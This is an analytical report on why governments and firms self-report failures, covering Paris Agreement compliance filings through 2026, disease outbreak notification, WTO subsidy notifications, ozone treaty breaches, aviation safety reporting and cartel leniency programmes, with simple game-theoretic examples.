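The first transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024, and new climate plans on 10 February 2025. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) shows that in April 2025, 37 parties still owed all or part of a mandatory report and another 11 had filed late. About 120 parties were required to report, so roughly 72 of them, or 60 per cent, had filed in full and on time.

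Climate plans were further behind, with 171 of 195 parties yet to submit a new one. The committee opened cases against all parties whose documents were still missing when it met, but not against those that had filed late before then. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026) gives the total as 208 parties. The agreement has only 195, so this must be the number of cases, since many parties owed both documents.

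The numbers then fell, as the annual report and UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) record:

| End of committee meeting | Parties without a new climate plan | Parties with a mandatory report missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

By July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with a duty to report had reported, as had 28 of the least developed countries and small island states. The totals have since risen to 140 transparency reports and 167 climate plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) explains that the draft's proposed pact failed at the conference amid disputes over fossil fuels and finance.

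C2ES credits the committee with a significant rise in compliance. The committee's letters may have helped, but most of the missing plans arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the COP30 conference in Brazil, when governments without a plan were also under pressure from others. The committee wrote to every party with a missing document, so there is no comparison group, and nobody can say how many plans would have arrived without the letters.

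The replies to the committee are more revealing. At its October 2025 meeting it considered answers from 63 parties about their climate plans and from seven about their reports. UNFCCC's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025) lists their reasons:

- money that was insufficient, late or uncertain, and funding bodies that were slow to respond
- gaps in emissions data, modelling skills and inventory systems
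- changes of government or staff, slow approval procedures, and trouble with recruitment and contracts
- political instability and armed conflict

The managerial school would predict roughly this list of reasons for delay, but a government with other reasons would also choose it, and the committee did not investigate. C2ES (2025) notes that an international initiative had secured funding for every developing country's first two transparency reports. The complaint about money can still be true, because money in a fund may take years to reach the officials who compile an inventory.

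Four parties asked to talk to the committee at that meeting, and it met them by video because it could not afford to meet in person. Some had received support, and others found the support insufficient. But all four already had open cases, and neither the October 2025 report nor the July 2026 report records any party referring itself.

By October 2025, more than 45 parties had not sent the committee an explanation. By July 2026, after several reminders, 12 parties that had missed a deadline had still not answered. The committee invited them to a consultation and discussed naming them in its published report, but members could not agree and postponed the question until September 2026. Anyone can already look up the missing plans in a public registry, so naming the parties would add only the committee's authority. The disagreement repeats the one Rajamani described in 2017, over whether an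 official statement of fact is a punishment.

Cases about the content of reports have barely begun. In July 2026 the committee considered 43 final reports from the expert reviewers, but it was still working out what counts as a significant and persistent inconsistency. Persistence is hard to establish from a single report, and the second round of reports is not due until 31 December 2026.

### The United States leaves again

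President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, reducing the agreement's membership from 195 to 194. The United States therefore has no transparency report due under the agreement this December. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, under which the country had reported its emissions since the 1990s. The committee's July 2026 report notes that the public registry was still labelling the climate plans of some non-members as "active".

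This was the second American departure, after one that lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target, so the United States was not leaving to avoid one. Canada faced a deduction when it left Kyoto, but the American departures show that a non-punitive design does not guarantee membership either. The design may still have helped to attract members. All 194 remaining parties had a climate plan in force in July 2026, whereas Kyoto limited the emissions of fewer than 40 countries. A large part of the reason is probably that the content of the plans is voluntary, unlike the Kyoto limits.

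### Are the reports true?

The committee's record is almost entirely about whether countries submitted their documents. The rise from 72 reports filed on time to 105 filed in total is an encouraging sign of effort and administration, but it does not show that the reports are honest, since a false report would also be counted.

Misstatement is possible because most emissions inventories are calculated. A ministry multiplies statistics on activities such as burning coal or keeping cattle by standard estimates of the gas that each unit releases. Expert reviewers can ask questions and check whether the method follows the guidelines and the totals are consistent, but they work mainly from what the government gives them. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, found the first expert reviews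 "facilitative and constructive". That fairly describes how the reviewers behaved, but a cooperative review does not test whether the underlying statistics are true.

Governments also have very little to confess under the Paris Agreement, because a party must prepare a climate plan and pursue measures "with the aim of achieving" its objectives but has no duty to achieve them. If Norvia tries to hold its emissions to 100 million tonnes and ends up at 130 million, it has a shortfall but has broken no rule. Reporting the 130 million honestly means admitting a failure, which may be embarrassing, but not a breach. Evidence for the theory that governments confess violations when they expect help must therefore come from cases in which there was a violation.

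In the disclosure condition, both penalties, s and S, are zero by design. The harm from revealing information to rivals, L, is usually small, because a country's total emissions are seldom a military or commercial secret. The gain from hiding a missed target, G, is mostly avoiding bad publicity. With stakes this low, governments might report truthfully under almost any rules.

Any pressure on governments comes from the other governments and outsiders who read their reports. At the questioning session in June 2026, governments asked Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and others about progress towards their 2030 targets and the policies they would use to meet them. Cogswell (2026), in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable*, describes the questions as non-confrontational but thinks the sessions could do more for accountability than they have so far. Elliott (2026),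 in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, used the governments' own reports to examine whether the largest economies are on track. Both work at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. Governments that expected such readers had a reason to be careful with their figures, but also a reason to make them look good.

The Maryland brief found that the public stage of the review had drawn far less attention from governments and civil society than its designers envisioned. Only 49 parties had been through a questioning session by July 2026.

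A better test would be whether the gap between reported emissions and measurements that governments do not control, such as satellite readings of methane, is smaller for parties that face no penalties. For industrialised countries, the Kyoto years could serve as the comparison, but instruments and inventory methods have improved since then, and it would be hard to separate the effect of those improvements from that of the rules.

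Most governments also do not yet have to say whether they met their targets. Most climate plans in the first round set targets for 2030, while the first transparency reports mainly cover emissions up to 2022. Each government must state in its first report covering the target year whether it met the target. For 2030 targets, that report is due at the end of 2032. A government that missed its target can say so without admitting a breach. If it falsely claims success, the committee will need its consent to look into the claim.

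## Do governments and professionals report more when reporting costs them less?

Governments have so little at stake in their Paris Agreement reports that those reports cannot show whether people report more honestly when they have less to lose. Other fields offer a better test because what reporters have to lose by reporting changed at a known date or differs between reporters.

The most careful studies are about disease outbreaks. When a government tells the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak, it files an incident report, disclosing that something went wrong without admitting that anyone broke a rule. Reporting can still cost the country money, because other countries may turn away its travellers and goods.

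### Meningitis and the Hajj

In 1987 meningitis spread among pilgrims at the Hajj in Mecca, and the next year Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination. The vaccine cost $55, more than many African pilgrims could pay, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. An African government that reported meningitis might therefore make the journey harder for its own citizens. In 1996, after a large epidemic south of the Sahara, governments gained a reason to report cases when the WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed a threshold.

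Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, followed 54 African countries through both policy changes. They counted a country as reporting in any year it told the WHO of at least one case. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting fell by about five percentage points a year under the Saudi requirement and rose by about six points a year under the vaccine scheme. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change significantly.

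Most of the fall came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. A government inside the belt could hardly claim to have no meningitis, so it had less to gain from not reporting it.

The data cover only reported outbreaks, and the true number is unknown. Both policies also followed unusually large epidemics, so part of the fall after 1987 may be a return to normal. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control, the fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only weakly significant, while the rise was still 6.6 points. The WHO introduced a standard reporting method together with the vaccine scheme, which could explain some of the rise, though better methods should have helped most inside the belt and the larger increase came outside it. A government might also inflate its count to reach the threshold for subsidised vaccine, and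 this test would count that as better reporting. The study is therefore stronger evidence that help increases reporting than that costs reduce it.

### Border closures

The WHO has no power to fine a country for having an outbreak. The punishment, if it comes, comes from other governments.

In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop examined how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She tested whether delays occurred because governments could not detect outbreaks or because they did not want to announce them, and found evidence that unwillingness contributed. Her data cannot include outbreaks that never came to light. Lack of capacity also matters. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff, laboratory tests and money as well as political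 obstacles.

Governments have tried to limit the harm they do one another by restricting traffic. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, a country that goes further than the WHO recommends must explain why within 48 hours, but it faces no penalty. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found that about a quarter of countries had ignored the WHO's advice on borders in earlier large outbreaks. In the first three months of 2020, every country did. New restrictions clustered in the days after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January and after it called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, even though it had advised against closing borders. The timing can't prove that the announcements caused the closures, because the virus was also spreading, but the pattern held when Worsnop and colleagues accounted for that spread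 and for media coverage.

The Omicron variant of COVID-19 is the best-known example. South Africa first reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021 (Arise News, *South Africa punished for detecting new Omicron variant*). Britain stopped flights from South Africa within hours of South African scientists sharing their findings (The Economist, *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa*), and other governments took similar steps. On 27 November the South African foreign ministry complained that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" (DIRCO, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, 2021). It added that countries which had found new variants with no link to southern Africa were being treated very differently. WHO officials warned that travel bans could deter other countries from reporting variants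 (The Washington Times, 2021).

That warning is reasonable, but the episode does not confirm it. South Africa reported promptly, even though travel bans had been common for nearly two years and it could have expected them. To know whether the bans discouraged later reporting, a researcher would need to find a later variant that a government detected but did not report.

### When the WHO could publish without consent

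Governments can also report more when silence becomes riskier, even if reporting does them just as much harm. Until the International Health Regulations were revised in 2005, the WHO could not announce an outbreak unless the affected government confirmed it. On 27 November 2002, the WHO's monitoring network picked up signs of an outbreak in southern China, which turned out to be the respiratory disease SARS. Chinese officials dismissed the WHO's first request for information. After a second request in February 2003, they confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, after hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi had fallen ill. Under the revised rules, the WHO may share what it knows without the government's agreement if the risk to public health is serious enough.

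Suppose a country called Norvia has an outbreak of fever. If the news comes out, Norvia will lose 3 units from border closures, whoever announces it. It will receive medical help worth 1 unit only if it reports the outbreak itself, so reporting leaves it with a net loss of 2. If there is a one-in-four chance that the WHO will announce the outbreak anyway, the average loss from silence is 0.75, and Norvia keeps quiet. If the chance rises to nine in ten, the average loss from silence is 2.7, and Norvia reports.

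Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, tested a version of this argument. She reasoned that governments on good terms with rich countries had reason to report even under the old rules, because they could expect aid and mild restrictions. Politically isolated governments could expect closed borders and little aid, so the reform should have changed their behaviour most. She compared 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, using 2,874 outbreak notices she collected from the WHO's website. She measured isolation by how much each country's votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States.

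Notices from isolated countries increased relative to the rest after the reform, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A country one point further from the United States on the voting scale had a relative increase of about 8 per cent in the simplest model and 38 per cent in the fullest. Both estimates use annual counts with one added so that zeros can be included. Ge found no such increase among countries isolated from China or Russia.

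A more basic difficulty is that the reform let the WHO publish notices without a government's confirmation, so a higher count might reflect a bolder WHO rather than more candid governments. The result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation. She dates the reform from 2005, when governments adopted it, rather than 2007, when it took effect, because the WHO had already shown during SARS that it would act without their consent.

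If her account is right, the reform got isolated countries to report more by threatening them with exposure instead of promising gentle treatment, and it left them at greater risk of border closures. Silence also protects a government only up to a point. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* points out that trading partners who distrust a country's reports may restrict trade before any outbreak is known, in which case the government already suffers some of the harm that reporting would bring.

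### Why governments don't notify their subsidies

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must notify it each year of the subsidies they give to their industries. Article 25.7 of the subsidies agreement is meant to make this safe for governments. It provides that notifying a measure does not prejudge whether it is legal, what effects it has or even whether it is a subsidy. A government can therefore report a measure without admitting that it broke the rules.

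Many WTO members do not file their subsidy notifications. Steel Market Update (2016) reported that in October 2016 the chair of the subsidies committee complained that 63 members had still not submitted a notification for 2013 and 57 had not submitted one for 2011. Some had never filed. IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist over Poor Notification Records* reports that at a later October meeting, more than half of the 164 members were missing the previous year's notification. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, has charted a clear rise in the number of non-reporting members since 1995. At the committee's meeting on 30 April 2026, the chair again expressed concern about low compliance and urged members to catch up, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

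Some of this is due to limited capacity. Subsidies may be scattered across ministries, provinces and tax codes, and the WTO is running workshops in 2026 to help officials from developing countries prepare their notifications. But governments also face almost no consequences for staying silent, and the legal disclaimer leaves the main deterrent to candour in place. A rival government can read a notification, work out which exporters benefit, and put an extra duty on their goods or start a legal dispute. This risk falls under L in the disclosure condition, the harm from what a disclosure reveals to rivals, and no clause about legal status can remove it.

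A member that believes it has no subsidies worth reporting can file a "nil" notification, and a false "nil" still counts as a filing.

If a government fails to notify a subsidy, the agreement lets another member report it to the committee. In October 2011 the United States used this right to list about 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. American officials had to find the programmes first, which takes translators and trade lawyers that most members cannot afford.

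Several governments have proposed penalties for WTO members that fail to report. In 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others suggested that a member more than a year late should pay a surcharge on its budget contribution and lose the right to chair WTO bodies. After another year it would be labelled "inactive". Developing countries could avoid these measures by explaining what they lacked and asking for help. That exemption is well designed because it gives governments a reason to admit when they cannot report. In January 2020 the United States, the European Union and Japan proposed prohibiting any unreported subsidy that another member had exposed, unless the government responsible then supplied the missing information.

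Both proposals would penalize members that don't report more than those that do, a distinction the agreement does not make now. They also need consensus, so members with overdue notifications would have to agree to be penalized.

### Admitted and hidden breaches of the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments that admit a failure can receive money and technical help. A party that concludes it cannot comply, despite its "best, bona fide efforts", may write to the secretariat to explain why. Another party or the secretariat can also start a case. A committee of ten governments then tries to agree a plan with the country concerned. The conference of the parties can offer the help, issue a caution, or suspend privileges under the treaty, including trade in the controlled chemicals and access to finance.

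In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might not be able to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the 1996 deadline. Their economies had shrunk after the collapse of communism, and they asked for more time. The committee treated the statement as a self-report. The parties backed international funding for Russia but tied it to annual data and regular reviews of progress. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions. It stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

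This is close to what supporters of facilitative review hope for, since the governments announced a breach before it happened and reviewers responded with help. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because Russia needed foreign money to convert its large, well-known factories and could not have hidden them for long. The procedure also threatened to withhold help, so it is unclear from this case whether the help alone would have been enough.

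The next serious breach came to light differently, through air sampling. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006 of CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam. Existing foam and old refrigerators still leak it, but those leaks should decline. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues used samples from remote stations to show that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter. They concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again.

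Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, then approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase, or 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, to eastern China. The rest could not be located, partly because large regions have no station near enough to detect their emissions. By 2019, after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

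It isn't clear that the Chinese government lied, because officials may have believed the figures they sent. The companies had a strong incentive to hide the illegal chemical, which was cheaper than its substitutes. If officials didn't know about it, the promise of a friendly review was irrelevant, because it applied to the government and not to the companies. A treaty that relies on self-reports will miss violations that governments fail to detect at home.

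### Human rights reports and their readers

UN human rights committees cannot punish a government for what it tells them. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons assembled data on governments' reports to one of these committees, the Committee Against Torture, and found that participation in the reporting process was associated with less torture and inhumane treatment (*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, *International Studies Quarterly*, 2019).

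*The Proof Is in the Process*, a 2020 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, documents four ways that reporting may influence a country's conduct, across several treaties. Officials who deal with the treaty committees may come to accept their standards, and ministries may learn how to collect data and correct problems. Campaigners and journalists may use the review to press for change, and the committees' comments may shape how courts and lawmakers read the treaty.

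The main weakness of this evidence is that governments largely decide whether and when to report. A government that has already begun to curb torture has less to be ashamed of and may report sooner, in which case better conduct would explain the reporting. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. The two articles also don't compare punitive and non-punitive regimes or measure how truthful the reports are.

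These studies are still useful here for understanding how reporting may improve conduct. In the torture study, Creamer and Simmons found NGOs writing their own "shadow" reports, newspapers covering the reviews and legislators discussing the subject. This attention makes reporting more uncomfortable for the government. If publicity is part of what improves conduct, making reporting as painless as possible could lose some of the benefit.

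### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in protecting people who report their own errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine an American pilot who drifts from an assigned altitude, or suspend the pilot's licence. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because pilots had been wary of reporting to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA may not use them to bring a case unless they concern accidents or crimes.

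A pilot who files also gets a form of insurance. If the FAA learns of the same error from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension on these conditions:

- the pilot filed within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it
- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence or qualification
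- the FAA has found no violation by the pilot in the past five years

A pilot who is caught and has not filed a report faces the usual penalty, so this system works more like leniency, although it is often called non-punitive. It improves on leniency for the person confessing, because the FAA never sees who filed and a report therefore does not make detection more likely. Filing takes a few minutes and can only reduce any eventual penalty. A government reporting to a treaty body does not have this protection, because the other parties need to know which country has fallen short.

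Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked prosecution and exposure in the press, and few did so. A law passed that year made reports confidential and gave immunity to those who filed them, but it also made reporting compulsory and penalized failure to report. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, the country's air traffic control provider received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

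The second comparison is fairer, because many of the 980 reports concerned events that nobody was previously expected to report. A threefold rise is still large, and flying in Denmark is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in twelve months. But the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a duty to report all at once, and there was no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from removing the penalty for reporting and how much from adding a penalty for failing to report.

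### Which failures come to light

Across these fields, people and governments tended to admit failures they had not chosen, especially if admitting them brought help or protection. Controllers reported slips, African governments reported meningitis when vaccine was on offer, and Russia reported that it could not afford to convert its factories. They were also more willing to report when the facts were likely to emerge anyway, as with an epidemic inside the meningitis belt.

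When somebody profited from hiding a failure, outsiders had to find it. Air samples revealed the new CFC-11 emissions, and American trade officials found the unreported subsidies. In both cases the formal penalty for an honest report was already low or absent, so reducing it would have made little difference.

Aviation has the most impressive numbers, but its regulators don't grant immunity for deliberate violations. The increase in Danish reports is therefore good evidence that immunity encourages people to report mistakes, but almost no evidence that it would encourage them to report deliberate violations.

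## Why do cartel members confess, and does the method carry over to treaties?

Competition authorities offer immunity to firms that break the rules on purpose, which aviation regulators refuse to pilots who do so. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices, share out customers or rig bids. Its members usually know that they are breaking the law and profit from it, yet many confess. Of 132 cartels that the European Commission punished between 1996 and 2020, 74 per cent came to light because a member applied for leniency. Offering leniency while threatening the members that stay silent can therefore get confessions from deliberate violators, which the reporting systems for mistakes do not attempt.

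### From first call to immunity

Suppose lawyers at a paint company discover that its sales managers have been fixing prices with a rival. If the competition authority finds out, the company faces a heavy fine. The managers may face prison, since 21 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have criminal penalties for at least some cartel conduct.

The company's lawyers can ask the authority, without naming their client, whether immunity is still available. If it is, many authorities will give the company a "marker", which holds its place in the queue while it gathers evidence. The company then has to hand over documents, make its staff available and keep cooperating while the authority builds a case. This can mean reconstructing meetings from years ago and tracing employees who have left.

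The first company to confess pays no fine. In the European Union, companies that confess later can still get smaller reductions, but in the United States only the first can qualify for immunity. American immunity also covers directors and employees who cooperate, so the people who fixed the prices have their own reasons to want the company to confess.

### The fear of coming second

Two hypothetical paint makers, Alder and Birch, have a price-fixing agreement. If both keep quiet, each expects another $3 million in profit. The authority has a one-in-ten chance of finding the cartel unaided and would fine each firm $10 million. The expected fine is therefore $1 million per firm, so each expects a net gain of $2 million if both stay silent.

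If only one firm confesses, it pays nothing and gives up the extra profit, while the other pays $10 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each pays $5 million on average. The table lists Alder's payoff first, in millions of dollars.

| | Birch keeps quiet | Birch confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps quiet | 2, 2 | −10, 0 |
| Alder confesses | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

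Alder should keep quiet if it is certain that Birch will do the same, and confess if it is certain that Birch will confess. If it is unsure, its choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to Birch confessing. Silence is then worth 2(1 − q) − 10q to Alder and confessing is worth −5q, so Alder does better to confess once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Birch can make the same calculation, and each firm knows that the other can, so a modest doubt about the other's silence may be enough to lead both to confess.

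The more likely the authority is to find the cartel on its own, the less Alder has to doubt Birch's silence before confessing becomes the better choice. If the authority's chance rises to one in four, silence is worth only $0.5 million when both firms keep quiet, and Alder should confess if it sees more than a one-in-eleven chance that Birch will. If the authority's chance is above three in ten, Alder should confess whatever Birch does. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) describes a similar pattern in Joseph Harrington's 2008 model. When detection is unlikely, cartels are stable and nobody confesses, and when it is likely, they collapse and everybody does.

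Kaplow and Shavell's scheme had to charge violators who confessed, or it would have stopped deterring violations. A leniency programme can waive the whole penalty for the first cartel member to confess and still deter cartels, because the other members still pay and no firm can be sure of being first.

### Making the reward certain

The United States had a leniency programme before 1993 but did not use it in practice. According to Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, that year's reform made the programme simpler and promised larger rewards, including a clean record for every employee who cooperated. He said senior executives were the most interested (OECD, *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on The Future of Effective Leniency*, 2024).

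The rate of applications rose twentyfold. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the same meeting, points out that American prosecutors were also stepping up criminal cases against price-fixers at the time, so the new rewards may not explain the whole increase.

The European Commission introduced its first leniency programme in 1996 but kept wide discretion over how to reward a confession. In February 2002 it guaranteed full immunity to the first firm that supplied evidence before an investigation began. It also opened immunity to ringleaders who had not forced others to join. Before this change, firms had applied for leniency before the Commission began investigating in only 24 per cent of the cartels it detected. Zhou found that the share nearly tripled afterwards.

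### How leniency can help a cartel

A discount for confessing also makes it cheaper to get caught. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo, whose 2003 model started much of the theoretical work on leniency, concluded that authorities should accept confessions even after opening an investigation, because the evidence is valuable. But a cartel can plan for this. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each face a $10 million fine and agree to stay silent until inspectors arrive, then both apply for leniency. If the first applicant pays nothing and the second pays in full, the average fine falls to $5 million. If the second gets half off, the average is $2.5 million. With a one-in-ten chance of an inspection, the expected fine per firm has then dropped from $1 million to $250,000.

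Other theorists have looked for ways to keep firms tempted to betray a cartel without making collusion cheaper. Zhijun Chen and Patrick Rey favoured giving full immunity to the first firm to confess and nothing to the rest. Giancarlo Spagnolo suggested that the best scheme might even pay the first confessor the fines collected from the others. If Alder could collect Birch's $10 million by confessing, it would do so even if it trusted Birch completely, so Birch would be foolish to form a cartel with it.

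Leniency can also help a cartel discipline its members. A firm that secretly undercuts the agreed price risks a partner reporting the cartel in revenge, and immunity lets the partner do so without being punished. But the undercutting firm can protect itself by reporting the cartel at the same moment. Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger.

### Counting cartels that nobody has found

Authorities know only about the cartels they discover, so researchers cannot count all cartels before and after a reform. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead studied the timing of discoveries, using all American cartel charges over a 20-year span. Discoveries jumped immediately after the 1993 leniency reform, then quickly fell back to their earlier level. The jump remained after he controlled for the business cycle, the antitrust division's budget and the size of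 fines. He interpreted the jump as a sign of better detection and the later fall as a sign that firms were forming fewer cartels.

Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 10 a year. Leniency doubles its success rate, so it finds 20. If discoveries then fall to 10 while the success rate stays at one in five, only 50 cartels remain. But if firms have learned to keep their partners quiet and the rate has dropped back to one in ten, there are still 100. The published count is 10 in both cases. Miller's first result, that leniency exposed more cartels, is therefore more secure than his second, that it deterred them.

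Europe's first programme seems to have achieved less. Brenner, who studied 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003, found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after 1996 but that the Commission did not detect more cartels.

Many leniency applications come only after an investigation has begun, although officials and lawyers often describe leniency as a race to the authority's door. Zhou found that 54 per cent of 338 applications in European cases decided between 1996 and 2014 arrived after the Commission had opened an investigation. Within a cartel, successive applications were 32 weeks apart on average. He cites an estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of applications in the United States came after the Justice Department had begun to investigate. Such confessions help prosecutors prove a case, but they come from cartels the authority already suspects.

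Zhou then estimated how the chance that a silent firm would apply changed over time. A surprise inspection raised that chance in other markets where one of the firms under investigation was also colluding, but not in the market under investigation. Of 176 applications from cartels with overlapping members, 78 came within six months of a raid on a linked cartel. The 2002 guarantee increased applications before an investigation but had no effect once one was under way.

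Among the 683 corporate groups in the 132 European cartels mentioned earlier, a group was more likely to confess first if it faced a larger fine, or if it owned a larger share of the firms in its cartel and so had more to lose. Ringleaders tended to wait until another member had confessed, and then came forward more readily than the rest. Any one group was less likely to go first when the cartel had many members. Confessions were less likely to expose bid-rigging cartels, perhaps because a firm that admits to rigging a public tender may face corruption charges that the leniency programme cannot waive. These findings cover only cartels that the Commission caught, and the ones it missed may behave differently.

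### Experiments with students

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe every cartel, including those that escape detection. In one by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, published in 2012, cartels existed 26.4 per cent of the time when players could get leniency and 58.3 per cent of the time when they could not. In later work, the same group found that leniency could reduce collusion even if the authority had no chance of finding a cartel by itself. That fits the table above. Even with no inspectors, Alder should confess if it thinks Birch is more than 37.5 per cent likely to confess.

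Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021), in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, suspected that such results depended on what counted as a cartel. In earlier experiments with open conversation, players voted on whether to talk, and any group that chose to talk was automatically liable to a fine. Real competitors can talk legally, so Andres and colleagues let three players acting as firms exchange messages for 60 seconds before they set prices. A fourth player, acting as the competition authority, read the messages when a firm reported the cartel or during random checks in one round in ten, and then decided whether the firms had fixed prices. A competition lawyer later judged all the conversations.

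Leniency made no clear difference. Weighted by seriousness, cartels existed in 34 per cent of rounds in the 27 groups with leniency and in 32 per cent in the 23 groups without it. Average prices were almost identical. Players reported 10 of 44 cartels under leniency and 4 of 32 without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had enough groups to detect a large effect reliably, but it could have missed a moderate one. Together with the earlier experiments, it suggests that leniency works best when conspirators have to leave evidence when they coordinate, which one of them could hand over.

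### Why firms stopped coming forward

Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 58 per cent in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65 per cent across all 51 jurisdictions with complete figures. The average number of applications was already 42 per cent lower in 2019 than in 2015, before the pandemic made the decline worse.

Studies of Europe and the United States suggest that the share of cartels that escape detection has stayed high and fairly stable. Lapenta therefore doubts the most optimistic explanation, that leniency had deterred so many cartels that few remained to confess.

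Lawsuits offer another explanation for the fall in applications. Immunity from a fine does not protect a firm from customers who sue to recover what the cartel overcharged them. A firm that has confessed has little reason to appeal against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it first and it is the easiest firm to sue. The European Union, the United States and Brazil have all limited what a confessor can owe, but it may still have to pay. Lawsuits cannot fully explain the trend, because applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on private claims had not recently changed. Competition Law Insight also points out that applications in Europe recovered just as courts were awarding damages more often.

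Authorities may also have relied too heavily on confessions. A review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 found that all but two of the investigations had begun with an application for immunity, which means that the Commission was finding very little by other means. Baer told the OECD meeting that other detection methods had "atrophied" in the United States. As inspectors became less of a threat, firms had less to lose by keeping quiet, so the success of leniency may have weakened the fear of detection that it depended on.

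The quality of confessions was another worry. Baer described lawyers who carefully limited their clients' cooperation and held information back. Jonathan Kanter, who chaired the meeting, said that some firms treated an application as an insurance policy and made little real effort to disclose. The United States now requires a firm to report promptly after learning of a violation, partly to stop it from waiting to see whether the authority is already investigating.

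### A partial recovery

The number of applications worldwide rose from 201 in 2021 to 248 in 2022, according to the OECD, and to 383 in 2023, the highest since 2016 (OECD, 2025). The OECD's ten-year review, which leaves out American applications, records a 20 per cent fall in 2024. Compounded, the review's annual changes put the 2024 figure more than a third below the 2015 figure.

Leniency activity at the European Commission rose for the fourth consecutive year in 2024, a better result than the average, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*. Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartels, says that about half of its cartel cases now start without a leniency application. The Commission screens public data, including what companies tell investors on earnings calls, and runs an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. It intends to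 keep that share near half so that firms that stay silent run a real risk of being caught.

Jaspers also credits clearer guidance and an online filing system. In *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*, Freshfields lawyers who advise companies on these decisions doubt that either would do much to persuade a firm to confess. The renewed inspections are a more plausible cause, but applications rose in every region of the world in 2022, so the Commission's measures probably explain only part of the recovery.

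### Removing the fine removes the race

Leniency depends on the threat of a fine, so the comparison with non-punitive treaties fails, though their supporters sometimes have it in mind when they argue that gentle treatment brings honesty. Suppose the authority in the paint makers' case abolishes fines for everyone. If both firms keep quiet, each makes $3 million. If either confesses, the cartel ends and both make nothing. Alder can no longer lose by staying silent, however little it trusts Birch, and the authority has no fine to waive in return for a confession.

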